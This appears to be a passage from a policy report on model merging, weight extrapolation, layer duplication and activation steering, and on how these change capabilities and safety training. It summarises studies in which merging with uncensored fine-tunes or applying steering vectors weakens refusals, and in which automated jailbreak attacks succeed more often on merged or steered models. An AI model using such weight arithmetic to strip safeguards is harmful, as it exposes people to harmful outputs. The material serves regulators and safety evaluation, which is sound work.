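average loss = L∞(N) + A(N) / (k + b)

N is the number of parameters, k the number of specialists in the merge, and b a small correction. L∞(N) is a floor that merging can't get below, and A(N) is the part that merging can reduce. If b is zero, merging two specialists leaves half of that part, five leave a fifth, and nine leave a ninth. This fits their finding that most of the improvement arrives by the fifth or sixth specialist. At that point the merge comes close to a single model fine-tuned on all the subjects, and merging takes negligible processor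 time.

The floor is reassuring because it means nobody can keep improving a small model just by adding more fine-tunes. A larger base model lowers the floor, and better specialists probably would too. But the formula describes the average over many sets of equally weighted specialists, and a search could find a set that does much better. The formula also predicts loss, which can stay almost the same while abilities improve a great deal, as happened with OpenAI's reasoning models.

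### Abilities that merging does not reach

Task arithmetic can only change a model's weights by some combination of the parents' changes. If two French fine-tunes of the two-weight model are at (1.4, 2.0) and (1.6, 2.0), scaling and adding their task vectors can give the first weight any value but cannot change the second.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether this limit matters. They used models that had learned to answer questions about another model's internal activations. They merged two of these models, one that had learned to classify activations and one that had learned to answer questions about another model's hidden instructions. A third model, trained on both tasks together, could sometimes uncover a secret word that another model was hiding, although nobody had trained it to do this. It succeeded 23.7 percent of the time, while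 neither of the first two models got above 9.5 percent. Their merges scored between 6.2 and 12.6 percent.

The merged model lacked the ability because even the best possible combination of the parents' task vectors captured only 37 percent of the change that joint training had made, measured by squared length. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added the missing part back, the ability returned almost in proportion. They merged only LoRA adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, so merges of complete fine-tunes might behave differently.

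In the Japanese experiment, each half of the ability already existed in some parent model, whereas in this one the ability came from training on both tasks at once. Dangerous abilities could be of either sort. Help with making a pathogen might need biological knowledge from one model and long-range planning from another, which a merge could plausibly combine. It might also need practical judgement that a model acquires only by working on such problems, which merging would be unlikely to supply.

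A small amount of training after a merge can get around the limit. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Broader Look at Model Merging* that merged models perform worse than the individual specialists. They fine-tuned merges briefly on a small set of examples from each task. For one image model covering nine tasks, accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, and almost all of the gain came from weight changes that no combination of the parents could produce. Even with only one example per category, fine-tuning beat adjusting the mix in their image tests. The largest language model they tested had 4 billion parameters, so the size of the gain may not carry over to large ones. Still, someone who evaluates only the raw merge could miss much of the capability that its next owner could get from it with brief fine-tuning.

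### Extrapolating a training run

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated twelve open-weight models, with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, past the end of their preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5 and kept the best. They measured how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's, with GPT-4 as the judge.

All twelve models improved. InternLM2-20B gained the most, rising from 36.1 to 46.2 percent, but GPT-4, the judge, tends to favour longer answers. After a correction for length, the same model rose only from 24.9 to 27.2 percent. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation can amplify accidental habits, such as writing at length, along with the intended ones. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning improved only slightly, so the method did more to make the answers appeal to GPT-4 than to make the models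 more capable.

They also showed that extrapolation can substitute for training. A model trained on 20 percent of the preference data won 12.9 percent of comparisons after correcting for length. Extrapolation raised this to 21.3 percent, higher than the 17.3 percent for a model trained on all the data.

By 2026 researchers had applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the training behind recent gains in reasoning. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, saving the weights at each of 500 steps. They found that most of the useful change in each block of weights lay along a single direction, and that the distance moved in that direction grew almost linearly over training. Their method, RELEX, finds the direction from the first 15 to 20 percent of the run, fits a line to the distance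 and extends it to predict the final weights.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After the full run | RELEX | Simple extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | 47.1 | 46.2 | 43.7 |

The figures are average scores on six mathematics tests. RELEX roughly matched the full run's scores with about a fifth of the training or less. It did not go far beyond them, and on the largest of the three models it fell slightly short. The full runs continued until the scores levelled off, so the method seems to reach the same level sooner. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why, since it links the simple movement of the weights to equally steady changes in the probabilities the model gives to each token.

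This matters more for counting compute than for judging danger. If a developer spends a fifth of its compute after pre-training, as DeepSeek did with R1, skipping 80 percent of that stage cuts the total by 16 percent. A model that would have taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would then take 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and fall below the European threshold with about the same abilities. That assumes the method works as well on a frontier model as on one with 8 billion parameters, which nobody has shown.

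Extrapolation is less useful to outsiders because it requires the earlier version of a model as well as the finished one. Zheng and colleagues found that the publishers of several well-known models, including Llama and Gemma, had not released the version from just before preference training.

### Running the same layers twice

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026), by David Noel Ng, describes the best-known case of layer duplication, a model with no new weights that took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024. Ng started with a fine-tune of Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers. He had noticed that Goliath-120b, a 2023 model that interleaved layers from two others, worked at all, even though it sent the output of later layers back into earlier ones. This suggested that a model might still work if its middle layers were run twice.

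Ng tested 3,241 arrangements of the model's 80 layers, using two gaming graphics cards and two short tests. The model had to give instant answers to very hard arithmetic in one test and judge how strongly a person in a story would feel certain emotions in the other. The best arrangement ran layers 45 to 51 a second time, which enlarged the model from 72 to 78 billion parameters.

The model's page on Hugging Face lists gains of 17.72 percent on one reasoning test and 8.16 percent on hard mathematics, but these are relative to the parent's scores. *MaziyarPanahi/calme-2.1-qwen2-72b* gives the parent's average as 43.61 and the new model's as 44.75. The reasoning score rose from 20.15 to 23.72 and the mathematics score from 36.03 to 38.97, while the score for following instructions fell by 1.67. The average gain of 1.1 points was enough for first place on a crowded leaderboard. The gain was probably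 not just a product of the search, because Ng had not used any of the leaderboard's tests to choose the layers.

Later results are mixed. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, report that duplicating the attention part of a model's first layers often gives a significant boost, even without training, whereas Ng had found that repeating the first layers whole did harm. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) supports Ng's focus on the middle layers. It reports that repeating layers 18 to 22 improved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of knowledge questions. But a model with 36 layers has 666 possible blocks to repeat, so the best result will look good partly by chance.

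Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran a stricter test on the same model, using ordinary text instead of the benchmarks to choose which layers to repeat. Repeating a quarter of the layers raised the score on school mathematics from 89.4 to 91.4 percent and on harder problems from 76.0 to 76.6. Neither gain was statistically significant, and each token took 25 percent more compute to produce. The larger Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long to run as the looped model but did significantly better on the harder problems. When they trained models to use the repeated layers, only the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, clearly benefited. At present, layer duplication seems to offer only a small and unreliable gain.

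### How much training a merge replaces

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit for gains like these. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
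2. Measure its performance with the new technique added.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would be needed to reach the improved score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If a technique improves a model trained with 10^23 FLOP as much as training it with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate this gain for techniques such as web browsing, step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning on better data. Most had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Their table does not include merging.

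The gain depends heavily on the test. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language tasks. A merge can likewise produce a large gain on one skill and hardly any on average.

The average gain from a typical merge appears tiny. Sukthanker and Cameron's 9-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 13 points higher than their 4-billion-parameter one on hard mathematics and science. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took 2.25 times the training compute. If scores also rise by the same amount each time compute doubles, one extra point requires between 6 and 14 percent more compute. By this rough estimate, the improvement of less than 1 percent that Hitit and colleagues usually found corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.1 or less.

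Extrapolation is easier to assess because Wei and colleagues measured the training it replaced. The gain is a factor of 5 to 7 for the reinforcement learning stage alone. It is only about 1.2 for a whole model that splits compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1 did, because pre-training still takes as much compute as before.

The published scores are not enough to work out the figure for the Japanese mathematics merge. A proper estimate would need a series of similar models, trained with increasing compute, to see which of them first reached the merge's 52 percent. Comparing the merge with Llama 2 70B, which has ten times the parameters and solved only 18 percent of the problems, would overstate the effect of merging. Abel, one of the unmerged parents, had already solved 30 percent, so part of the merge's lead over Llama 2 came from fine-tuning.

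The average effects of merging and extrapolation are well within the tenfold margin that Heim and Koessler suggested, but a merge that combines two halves of a dangerous skill might exceed it.

### How to test for a dangerous merge

None of these experiments measured a dangerous ability. To find out whether a merge can pass a danger level that no parent reached, researchers would first have to set the level and choose a test, perhaps a harmless task that needs the same skills. They would then test each parent at its best, with good prompts, tools and some fine-tuning. Otherwise a merge might seem to create an ability that one of the parents already had.

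The search for a good merge should use one set of questions and the final test another. If 1,000 merges could each solve 30 percent of problems on average, the top scorer on a set of 250 would still get about 39 percent by chance. The final test needs roughly 350 questions for each model to reliably distinguish one that solves 30 percent of problems from one that solves 40 percent.

The merged model should also be compared with a parent fine-tuned on the questions used in the search, because fine-tuning on the same data may produce any gain that the merge does. Another comparison should be with the unmerged parents passing a problem back and forth. If two lawful models can already reach the danger level together, merging them makes the ability more convenient to use but does not create the danger.

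Researchers would have to repeat this for many groups of parent models and report the best merges as well as the average. They should include pairs with complementary skills, since those have given the largest gain so far. If some merges passed the level when their parents could not, either separately or as a team, a law that covered only the parents would not be enough, even if the typical merge gained nothing.

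The size of the gap would also help regulators set a limit for the parent models. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which precautions start below the level of ability thought to be dangerous. If the dangerous level were 60 percent on some test and merges could add 22 points, as in the Japanese case, precautions would have to start at 38 percent, and many of the models covered would be harmless by themselves.

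## Whether merging and weight arithmetic weaken safety training

Merging a model that refuses harmful requests with one that complies usually weakens the refusals, often without lowering scores on ordinary tests. Merging a harmless skill into a model with strong safety training seems to do much less damage. Developers can also use weight arithmetic to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened.

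### How a merge loses something nobody meant to remove

Safety training is a form of fine-tuning, so it has a task vector. Suppose it moves the earlier two-weight base model from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.0, 2.4). The French fine-tune at (1.4, 2.0) started from the same base but has no training in refusing requests. Averaging the two fine-tuned models gives (1.2, 2.2), which keeps only half of the safety change. Averaging dilutes safety training whenever one parent lacks it.

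If the French model's maker had started from the safe model, there would be nothing to dilute, unless the French training itself moved the second weight back. Suppose it ended at (1.4, 2.1). Measured from the safe model, its task vector is (0.4, −0.3), and anyone who adds that vector to another model adds the −0.3 too. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, describe such a model with a formula that amounts to:

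θ_tuned = θ_ideal − u·s

Here s is the safety vector, θ_ideal is the model that fine-tuning would have produced if it had not affected safety, and u is the share of the safety vector that fine-tuning undid. In the example, s is (0, 0.4), θ_ideal is (1.4, 2.4) and u is 0.75.

A model that keeps half of the safety change may keep more or less than half of its effect. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the finished versions of two models with their own pre-trained bases in steps of 10 percent. They tested the mixtures on ToxiGen, which concerns hateful text. In their scoring, a higher score means a safer model.

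| Model | Base | Half finished model, half base | 90% finished model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 |

With a tenth of the base model mixed in, Gemma lost about two-thirds of the improvement from its later training, and Qwen lost all of it. Gemma's abilities barely changed at that ratio, so a regulator comparing capability profiles would see almost no difference. Its score for following instructions fell from 77.1 to 76.2 and its score on hard mathematics from 55.8 to 55.1, while its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 39.8 to 41.4.

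However, ToxiGen doesn't measure refusals. Gemma's score also barely changes from the base model to the even mixture, which suggests that the test has a floor there. The 90 percent mixtures scored only 2 to 4 points above the finished models on a test of hazardous knowledge, where dilution might have revealed a worse problem.

Hu and colleagues argue that such a merge adds no new risk, because it must be at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download. In their own Qwen results, though, all nine mixtures scored between 1 and 2.5 points below the base. The gap may be noise, but the claim that a merge must be at least as safe is too strong.

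### Merging in a new skill

In an early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that standard methods of merging specialist models into a safe one made it less safe, and that one unsafe parent model could compromise the result. They measured safety by giving the merged models fixed prompts and having a classifier, Llama Guard, judge the answers. To make merges safer, they generated synthetic safety examples and used them to optimize the mixing ratios for safety as well as performance. A developer has to repeat this optimization for every merge.

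Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, ran a more controlled test on newer models. They added either a mathematics skill or a public "uncensored" fine-tune, which no longer refuses requests, to three open-weight models. They used four merge methods at five strengths, producing 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed.

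| Base model | Harmful requests answered before merging | With the mathematics skill | With the uncensored fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% (both skills) | 51–65% (both skills) |

The merge method hardly mattered, since the four methods' results were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The result depended on the base model and on what was merged into it. Mistral, which had weak safeguards to begin with, lost some of them even when merged with a mathematics model.

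The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama is mostly a scoring error, which Ma and colleagues traced largely to requests for copyrighted text. The mathematics skill seems to have left these two models about as safe as before. Even with 120 merges, this evidence is limited, because each base model received only one harmless skill, as a small LoRA adapter. A full fine-tune changes more weights and could do more damage.

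Fixed prompts can also miss weaknesses. Safety training acts mainly on the first few words of a reply, so an attacker who gets the model past its usual opening can often get the rest. When Ma and colleagues used an automated attack to find wording that worked, on 50 of the requests, the share that the Qwen mathematics merges answered rose from 10–24 percent to 28–38 percent. The Llama merges stayed at 12 percent or less. A different attack succeeded on 66–76 percent of requests to the Qwen merges and 22–24 percent of those to the Llama merges, although both groups had looked safe on the fixed prompts.

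But the original, unmerged Qwen model went from 24 to 48 percent under the first attack, so the merged model inherited the weakness. Testing only with fixed prompts could badly mislead someone deciding whether a merged model is safe to release. In this case, it would still have shown roughly what the merge changed, provided that the evaluator ran the same tests on the parent model.

### Losing judgement and keeping refusals

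A merge can also damage safety while the refusal rate stays high. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the small model Gemma-3-1B, one to rate medical prompts on a four-level harmfulness scale and the other to refuse attempts to bypass its safeguards. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four methods.

| Model | Harm ratings correct | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
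|---|---|---|---|
| Rating version | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing version | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merges | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

The four merged models refused attacks nearly as often as before merging, so a regulator who checked only those refusals would have passed them all. But the models had lost nearly all their ability to distinguish mildly harmful prompts from very harmful ones, and they refused between 19 and 27 percent of harmless prompts.

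The two task vectors were nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.011, where 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, partly because the refusal version had trained on 262,000 examples and the other on about 9,000. TIES, which settles conflicts between parents in favour of the larger total change, favoured refusal at 73.5 percent of the weights where the two vectors conflicted.

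Length may not be the whole explanation, because a model can't both refuse a prompt and rate it. Even when Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the models merged with three of the four methods rated no more than 10.5 percent of prompts correctly. The fourth method, DARE combined with TIES, reached 20 percent, but its refusals fell to 29.2 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for TIES alone. So the choice of method can matter a lot, even though it hardly mattered in the 120 merges.

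### Adding refusals back

If fine-tuning has subtracted part of the safety vector, a developer can add it back. Adding a share g of the vector to a fine-tuned model gives:

θ_restored = θ_ideal − (u − g)·s

When g equals u, the model is exactly what fine-tuning should have produced. In practice nobody knows u, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used g = 0.5 throughout. They estimated s as the difference between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy without its safety training. They fine-tuned the chat model separately on five harmless data sets, covering instructions in three languages, code, and mathematics. They then asked each version 550 harmful questions and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

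| | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe answers after adding the safety vector | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| Relative loss in task performance | 2.4% | 0.5% |

The original chat model gave unsafe answers to 2.2 percent of the questions, so only the full fine-tunes came back close to that rate. The loss in ability is even smaller than it looks, because most of it comes from a coding test with 164 problems, on which the LoRA model solved two fewer and the full fine-tune one fewer.

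Some of the 550 questions had also helped to produce the safety vector, which makes that test a little easy. On 196 questions from another collection, unsafe answers from the LoRA models still fell from 18.2 to 5.9 percent. The repair worked less well in other languages. On questions in Vietnamese, it cut the LoRA models' unsafe answers from 54 to 27 percent.

Later papers report weaker results from adding a safety vector. In tests reported in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024), adding the vector brought the average preference for harmless answers to only 40–52 percent, while the paper's own method peaked at 86 percent on one set of questions. Researchers who propose a new method have a reason to find fault with the old one, but other papers have reported similar problems. *EnchTable* (2025) describes plain task arithmetic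 as limited in stability and generalisation, and *LSSF* (2026) identifies a part of the safety vector that suppresses general ability and should be left out of the repair.

Most newer methods therefore add less from the safe model. *SafeMERGE* merges in its layers only where the fine-tuned layers have drifted from safe behaviour. Another approach mixes a specialist's task vector with an alignment vector from the start. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues found in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that this made specialist models safer and preserved their usefulness. By July 2026, *TRACE* described merging as a dominant line of work on restoring safety after fine-tuning.

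It is hard to write a rule against merging itself, because a company that repairs its customer-service model and a person who removes a model's refusals may use equally little compute. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* notes that the arithmetic used for the repair can also remove safety training.

### Subtracting toxicity and extrapolating preferences

Subtraction can also make a model safer if the vector represents something unwanted. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the improvement depended on the vector's direction.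 Fine-tuning on polite comments worked less well, leaving 1.8 percent of outputs toxic and raising perplexity to 17.2.

GPT-2 is very old, and the method looks worse on a newer model. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Llama-2-7B in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, using two measures of toxicity where lower scores are better.

| | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average on four ability tests |
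|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Plain subtraction | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Refined subtraction | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

Plain subtraction helped a lot on one measure and little on the other, and it lowered ability by 4.4 points. A model fine-tuned on toxic text also learns things unrelated to toxicity, and plain subtraction removes those too. Damirchi and colleagues compared the toxic vector with those of seven unrelated fine-tunes, removed from it whatever they had in common, and subtracted only the rest. That reduced toxicity much further and lowered ability by less than 2 points.

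Extrapolating a model's weights past the end of preference training moves the model further towards whatever that training rewarded. Zheng and colleagues found gains of 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points in GPT-4's preference, after correcting for length, with no overall loss of ability. But a model can become more pleasing without refusing more requests. Extrapolation should strengthen refusals if the preference data rewarded caution, but it could weaken them if the data rewarded compliance.

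Extrapolation also has a limit. Hu and colleagues extrapolated the whole change from a base model to its finished version. At 1.1 times the original distance, the model scored 75.4 percent on following instructions and 55.1 percent on hard mathematics, but at twice the distance it scored 10.3 and 0.6 percent. Zheng's team had stopped at 1.5 times and had extended only the last stage of training, which is a much shorter step. Doubling the entire post-training change to make a model safer would probably break the model.

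### Predicting the result without a test

The parent-model argument relies on developers foreseeing what other people will do to their models, and Hacker and Holweg's scan relies on modifiers foreseeing the effects of their own changes. Developers and modifiers can both do this for one kind of merge, because anyone who mixes in a model without refusals should expect the merged model to lose refusals, as happened with all three bases that Ma's team tested.

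The obvious ways to predict a merge's effects have each failed in at least one case. The mixing ratio is a poor guide if mixing in a tenth of the base model can undo most of the safety gain. Yang and colleagues note that performance on ordinary tasks is also highly sensitive to the ratios, which is why most people choose them by testing. The angle between two task vectors didn't predict the result of the Gemma merges, where one skill disappeared even though the vectors were nearly at right angles.

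Ma and colleagues used a more specific check, measuring how far a task vector overlaps with the part of the weights responsible for refusals. This requires no data or test questions. The check distinguished fine-tunes that had lost their refusals from those that had learned a real skill. However, those refusals had been removed by the same recipe used to locate that part of the weights. The check doesn't catch harmless training that erodes safety by another route, or a base model that was already easy to attack. Ma and colleagues recommend using it to decide which merges to test with attacks first, not as a substitute for those tests.

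Choudhary and colleagues suggest a small experiment, not yet done, that would rescale their two full-data vectors to the same length before merging them. If the harm ratings then survived, the difference in length would explain why they hadn't before, and someone modifying a model could check for it in advance.

Testing whether prediction works in general would take a larger study. Researchers would collect many public fine-tunes of several base models and record each parent's refusal rate, the lengths and overlaps of the vectors, and the mixing ratio, all of which a modifier can know before merging. They would write down a prediction for each merge before making it, then test the merged model with both fixed prompts and attacks. The predictions would have to beat a simple guess, such as the weighted average of the parents' refusal rates. They would also have to hold for base models and ways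 of losing refusals that were not used to build the predictor, since the overlap check is weakest there.

The most important measure of the predictor is the share of unsafe merges that it classifies as safe. If it caught all of 59 unsafe merges drawn at random, the researchers could be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 20. The 120 merges described earlier aren't enough to establish this, because they contain only two added skills for each base. Until somebody tests the predictor on a suitable random sample, a rule that lets modifiers rely on a paper assessment should still require the basic refusal test on both the merge and its parents.

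## What steering and direct edits can change

Unlike merging, steering and direct edits don't require a second model. They can greatly change how a model behaves, including whether it refuses harmful requests, but there is much less evidence that either can give a model a difficult skill it lacked.

### Steering a model towards politeness

Suppose a company wants its model to be more polite. It first writes a few hundred questions, each with a polite answer and a rude one. At one layer, it then subtracts the model's average activations for the rude answers from those for the polite ones, which gives the steering vector, v. While the model writes an answer, the company's software adds the vector at that layer, multiplied by a number α that sets the strength:

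h_new = h + αv

Both halves of each pair are about the same subject, so subtracting the rude average from the polite one mostly removes the subject and leaves politeness. If activations had only two numbers, the polite average might be (0.9, 0.3) and the rude one (0.1, 0.2), which gives v = (0.8, 0.1). With α = 0.5, adding αv changes an activation of (0.4, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.65). A negative α pushes the model towards rudeness.

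In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a small early model, with a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings" and added the difference to the model's activations. At the best layer, this raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

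Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs of prompts to reduce noise. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter, a single token. Producing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. For a model with 7 billion parameters, processing 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, which an A100 at its full rated speed could do in under five seconds.

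### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing is a direct edit that replaces one stored fact with another. It relies on a common account of the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says researchers often think of these blocks as memories made of keys and values. One set of weights detects a pattern, such as the name of a museum, and a second set adds the associated information to the activations.

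Suppose the museum has a new director. The editor finds the pattern k that the museum's name produces and the output u that would lead the model to name the new director. The editor then changes the second set of weights, W:

W_new = W + (u − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly u, so the model now retrieves the new name. For any other pattern x, the output changes by (u − Wk) times (k·x)/(k·k). This change is zero if x is perpendicular to k, but patterns for similar things often overlap. If k is (1, 0) and a second museum's pattern is (0.5, 1), that museum's output changes by half of (u − Wk), even though nobody meant to edit it.

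Published methods adjust the formula to limit this damage, but Turner and colleagues list weight editing among the methods with known side effects on a model's overall performance.

### One computation with two descriptions

Many of the calculations inside a model have the form Wx + b. Here x is the input, W a table of weights and b the bias, a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Steering the output gives:

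(Wx + b) + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

Adding the vector at every token is therefore the same computation as adding it to the bias once and saving the file. If Wx is (3.0, 1.0), b is (0.5, 0.2) and αv is (0.4, 0.05), the result is (3.9, 1.25) either way. Turner and colleagues call steering vectors "virtual bias terms". *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters.

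In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), researchers steered models towards truthful answers at runtime. They also wrote the steering vectors into the biases of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and published the result as a stand-alone model. A company could call the runtime version an unmodified model with a runtime setting and the stand-alone version a modified model. A law based only on whether the weights had changed would treat the two differently, even if they gave identical answers.

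A bias can absorb a constant offset, although the table W can't, because its contribution depends on the input. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) states that the weights can't absorb such an offset, which is true of W but not of biases. Some models, including the Llama family, leave out most biases, so the editor has to add one. For a typical model with 70 billion parameters, that means adding about 8,000 numbers.

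The two computations are identical only if the steering applies to every token. Panickssery and colleagues steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. A change to the bias would also affect how the model processes the prompt.

Converting a weight change into a steering vector loses information. A change to W alters the output by an amount that depends on the input, and a constant vector can match that only on average. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *First-Order Steering*. They fine-tuned small adapters for three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. For each adapter, they calculated how a layer's activations begin to shift as the adapter's strength rises from zero, then averaged this shift over many prompts to get a steering vector.

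| Method, averaged over three small models | Answers in the intended style |
|---|---|
| Vector from contrasting examples, one layer | 27.4% |
| Vector translated from the adapters, one layer | 46.4% |
| Merged adapters, all layers | 79.9% |

The comparison favours the merged adapters because they act on every layer, while the vectors act on only one. When Kunda and colleagues also steered every layer, the score rose from 64.7 to 81.2 percent on one model but fell from 42.5 to 35.4 percent on another. The single-layer vectors fell furthest behind on the most complicated style, elaborate analogies, which they produced 19.8 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the merged adapters. The method also starts from fine-tuned adapters, so only its last step is free of training.

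*Steer2Edit* (2026) uses steering vectors to decide how to edit individual components of a model's weights. This gives developers another way to turn a change applied at runtime into a change to the model itself.

### How strong and reliable steering is

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, four of which appear below. Each figure is the average probability that Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters chooses the answer that shows the behaviour.

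| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The first three vectors worked in both directions, but adding the last one slightly reduced sycophancy, which it was meant to increase. Yet *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) lists sycophancy among the easiest behaviours to steer, so the results seem to depend a good deal on the model and the test. In that study, steering raised scores for making things up by more than 60 points compared with prompting, but it did 40 to 60 points worse than prompting at making a model act as a doctor or as Marie Curie.

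A steering vector that works on average can fail on a particular question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier tests on Llama 2 and Qwen models in which steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant portion of inputs, partly because the models preferred certain answer letters regardless of the question.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *IDEEA* that steering works less well when it uses one fixed direction for every input. They calculated several directions for the same trait and used the model's current activation to choose which to add. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this improved the combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 9.9 percent over the best fixed method. No single change to a bias can reproduce this kind of steering, because the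 vector varies with the input.

Prompting is sometimes more effective than steering. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports that steering raised an early Llama model's score on TruthfulQA from 30.5 to 43.5 percent. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5 percent, and doing both raised it to 51.4 percent. People can write worked examples without access to the model's weights.

Increasing α doesn't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues steered two models at many strengths and found that the tendency towards the chosen trait rose at first and then levelled off, while the models became worse at giving coherent, relevant answers. The same happened when they scaled up fine-tuned changes to the weights. They attribute this to large pushes moving activations outside the range the model learned to handle in training.

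### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

A vector meant to change one trait can change others. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models for two ordinary business purposes, refusing fewer harmless requests and answering in JSON, a standard data format. They then gave each model 400 harmful requests.

| Model and purpose | Intended effect | Harmful requests answered |
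|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, JSON format | Valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% | Rose from 0% to 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, fewer refusals | Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 0% | Rose from 2% to 38.5% |

The second result is larger but less surprising, because the researchers made that vector by contrasting refusals with acceptances. The JSON result is more troubling because the format is unrelated to safety. A company that assessed the JSON change on paper, as Hacker and Holweg's scan would require, would probably have found no major risk.

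Xiong and colleagues think this happens because safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually opens with an apology, but the JSON vector makes the model more likely to open with a bracket, after which it tends to answer. Their measurements fit this explanation, since steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens.

Steering also made the models easier to attack. One automated attack got answers to 77 percent of the harmful requests from the original Llama-2-7B, 88.75 percent from the JSON version and 95 percent from the version that refused less. The attacker could only send prompts, not control the vector. Two other attacks also succeeded more often, but the researchers tried them on only 50 requests, so a rise from 10 to 14 percent means two more answers. All three models are several years old, and the figures may not carry over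 to current ones.

Other studies have found side effects that are hard to predict. According to *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering against made-up answers usually had little other effect, but it weakened one model's refusals and made it far more openly biased. The same kind of steering moved different models' political views in opposite directions. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were the most likely to change by accident.

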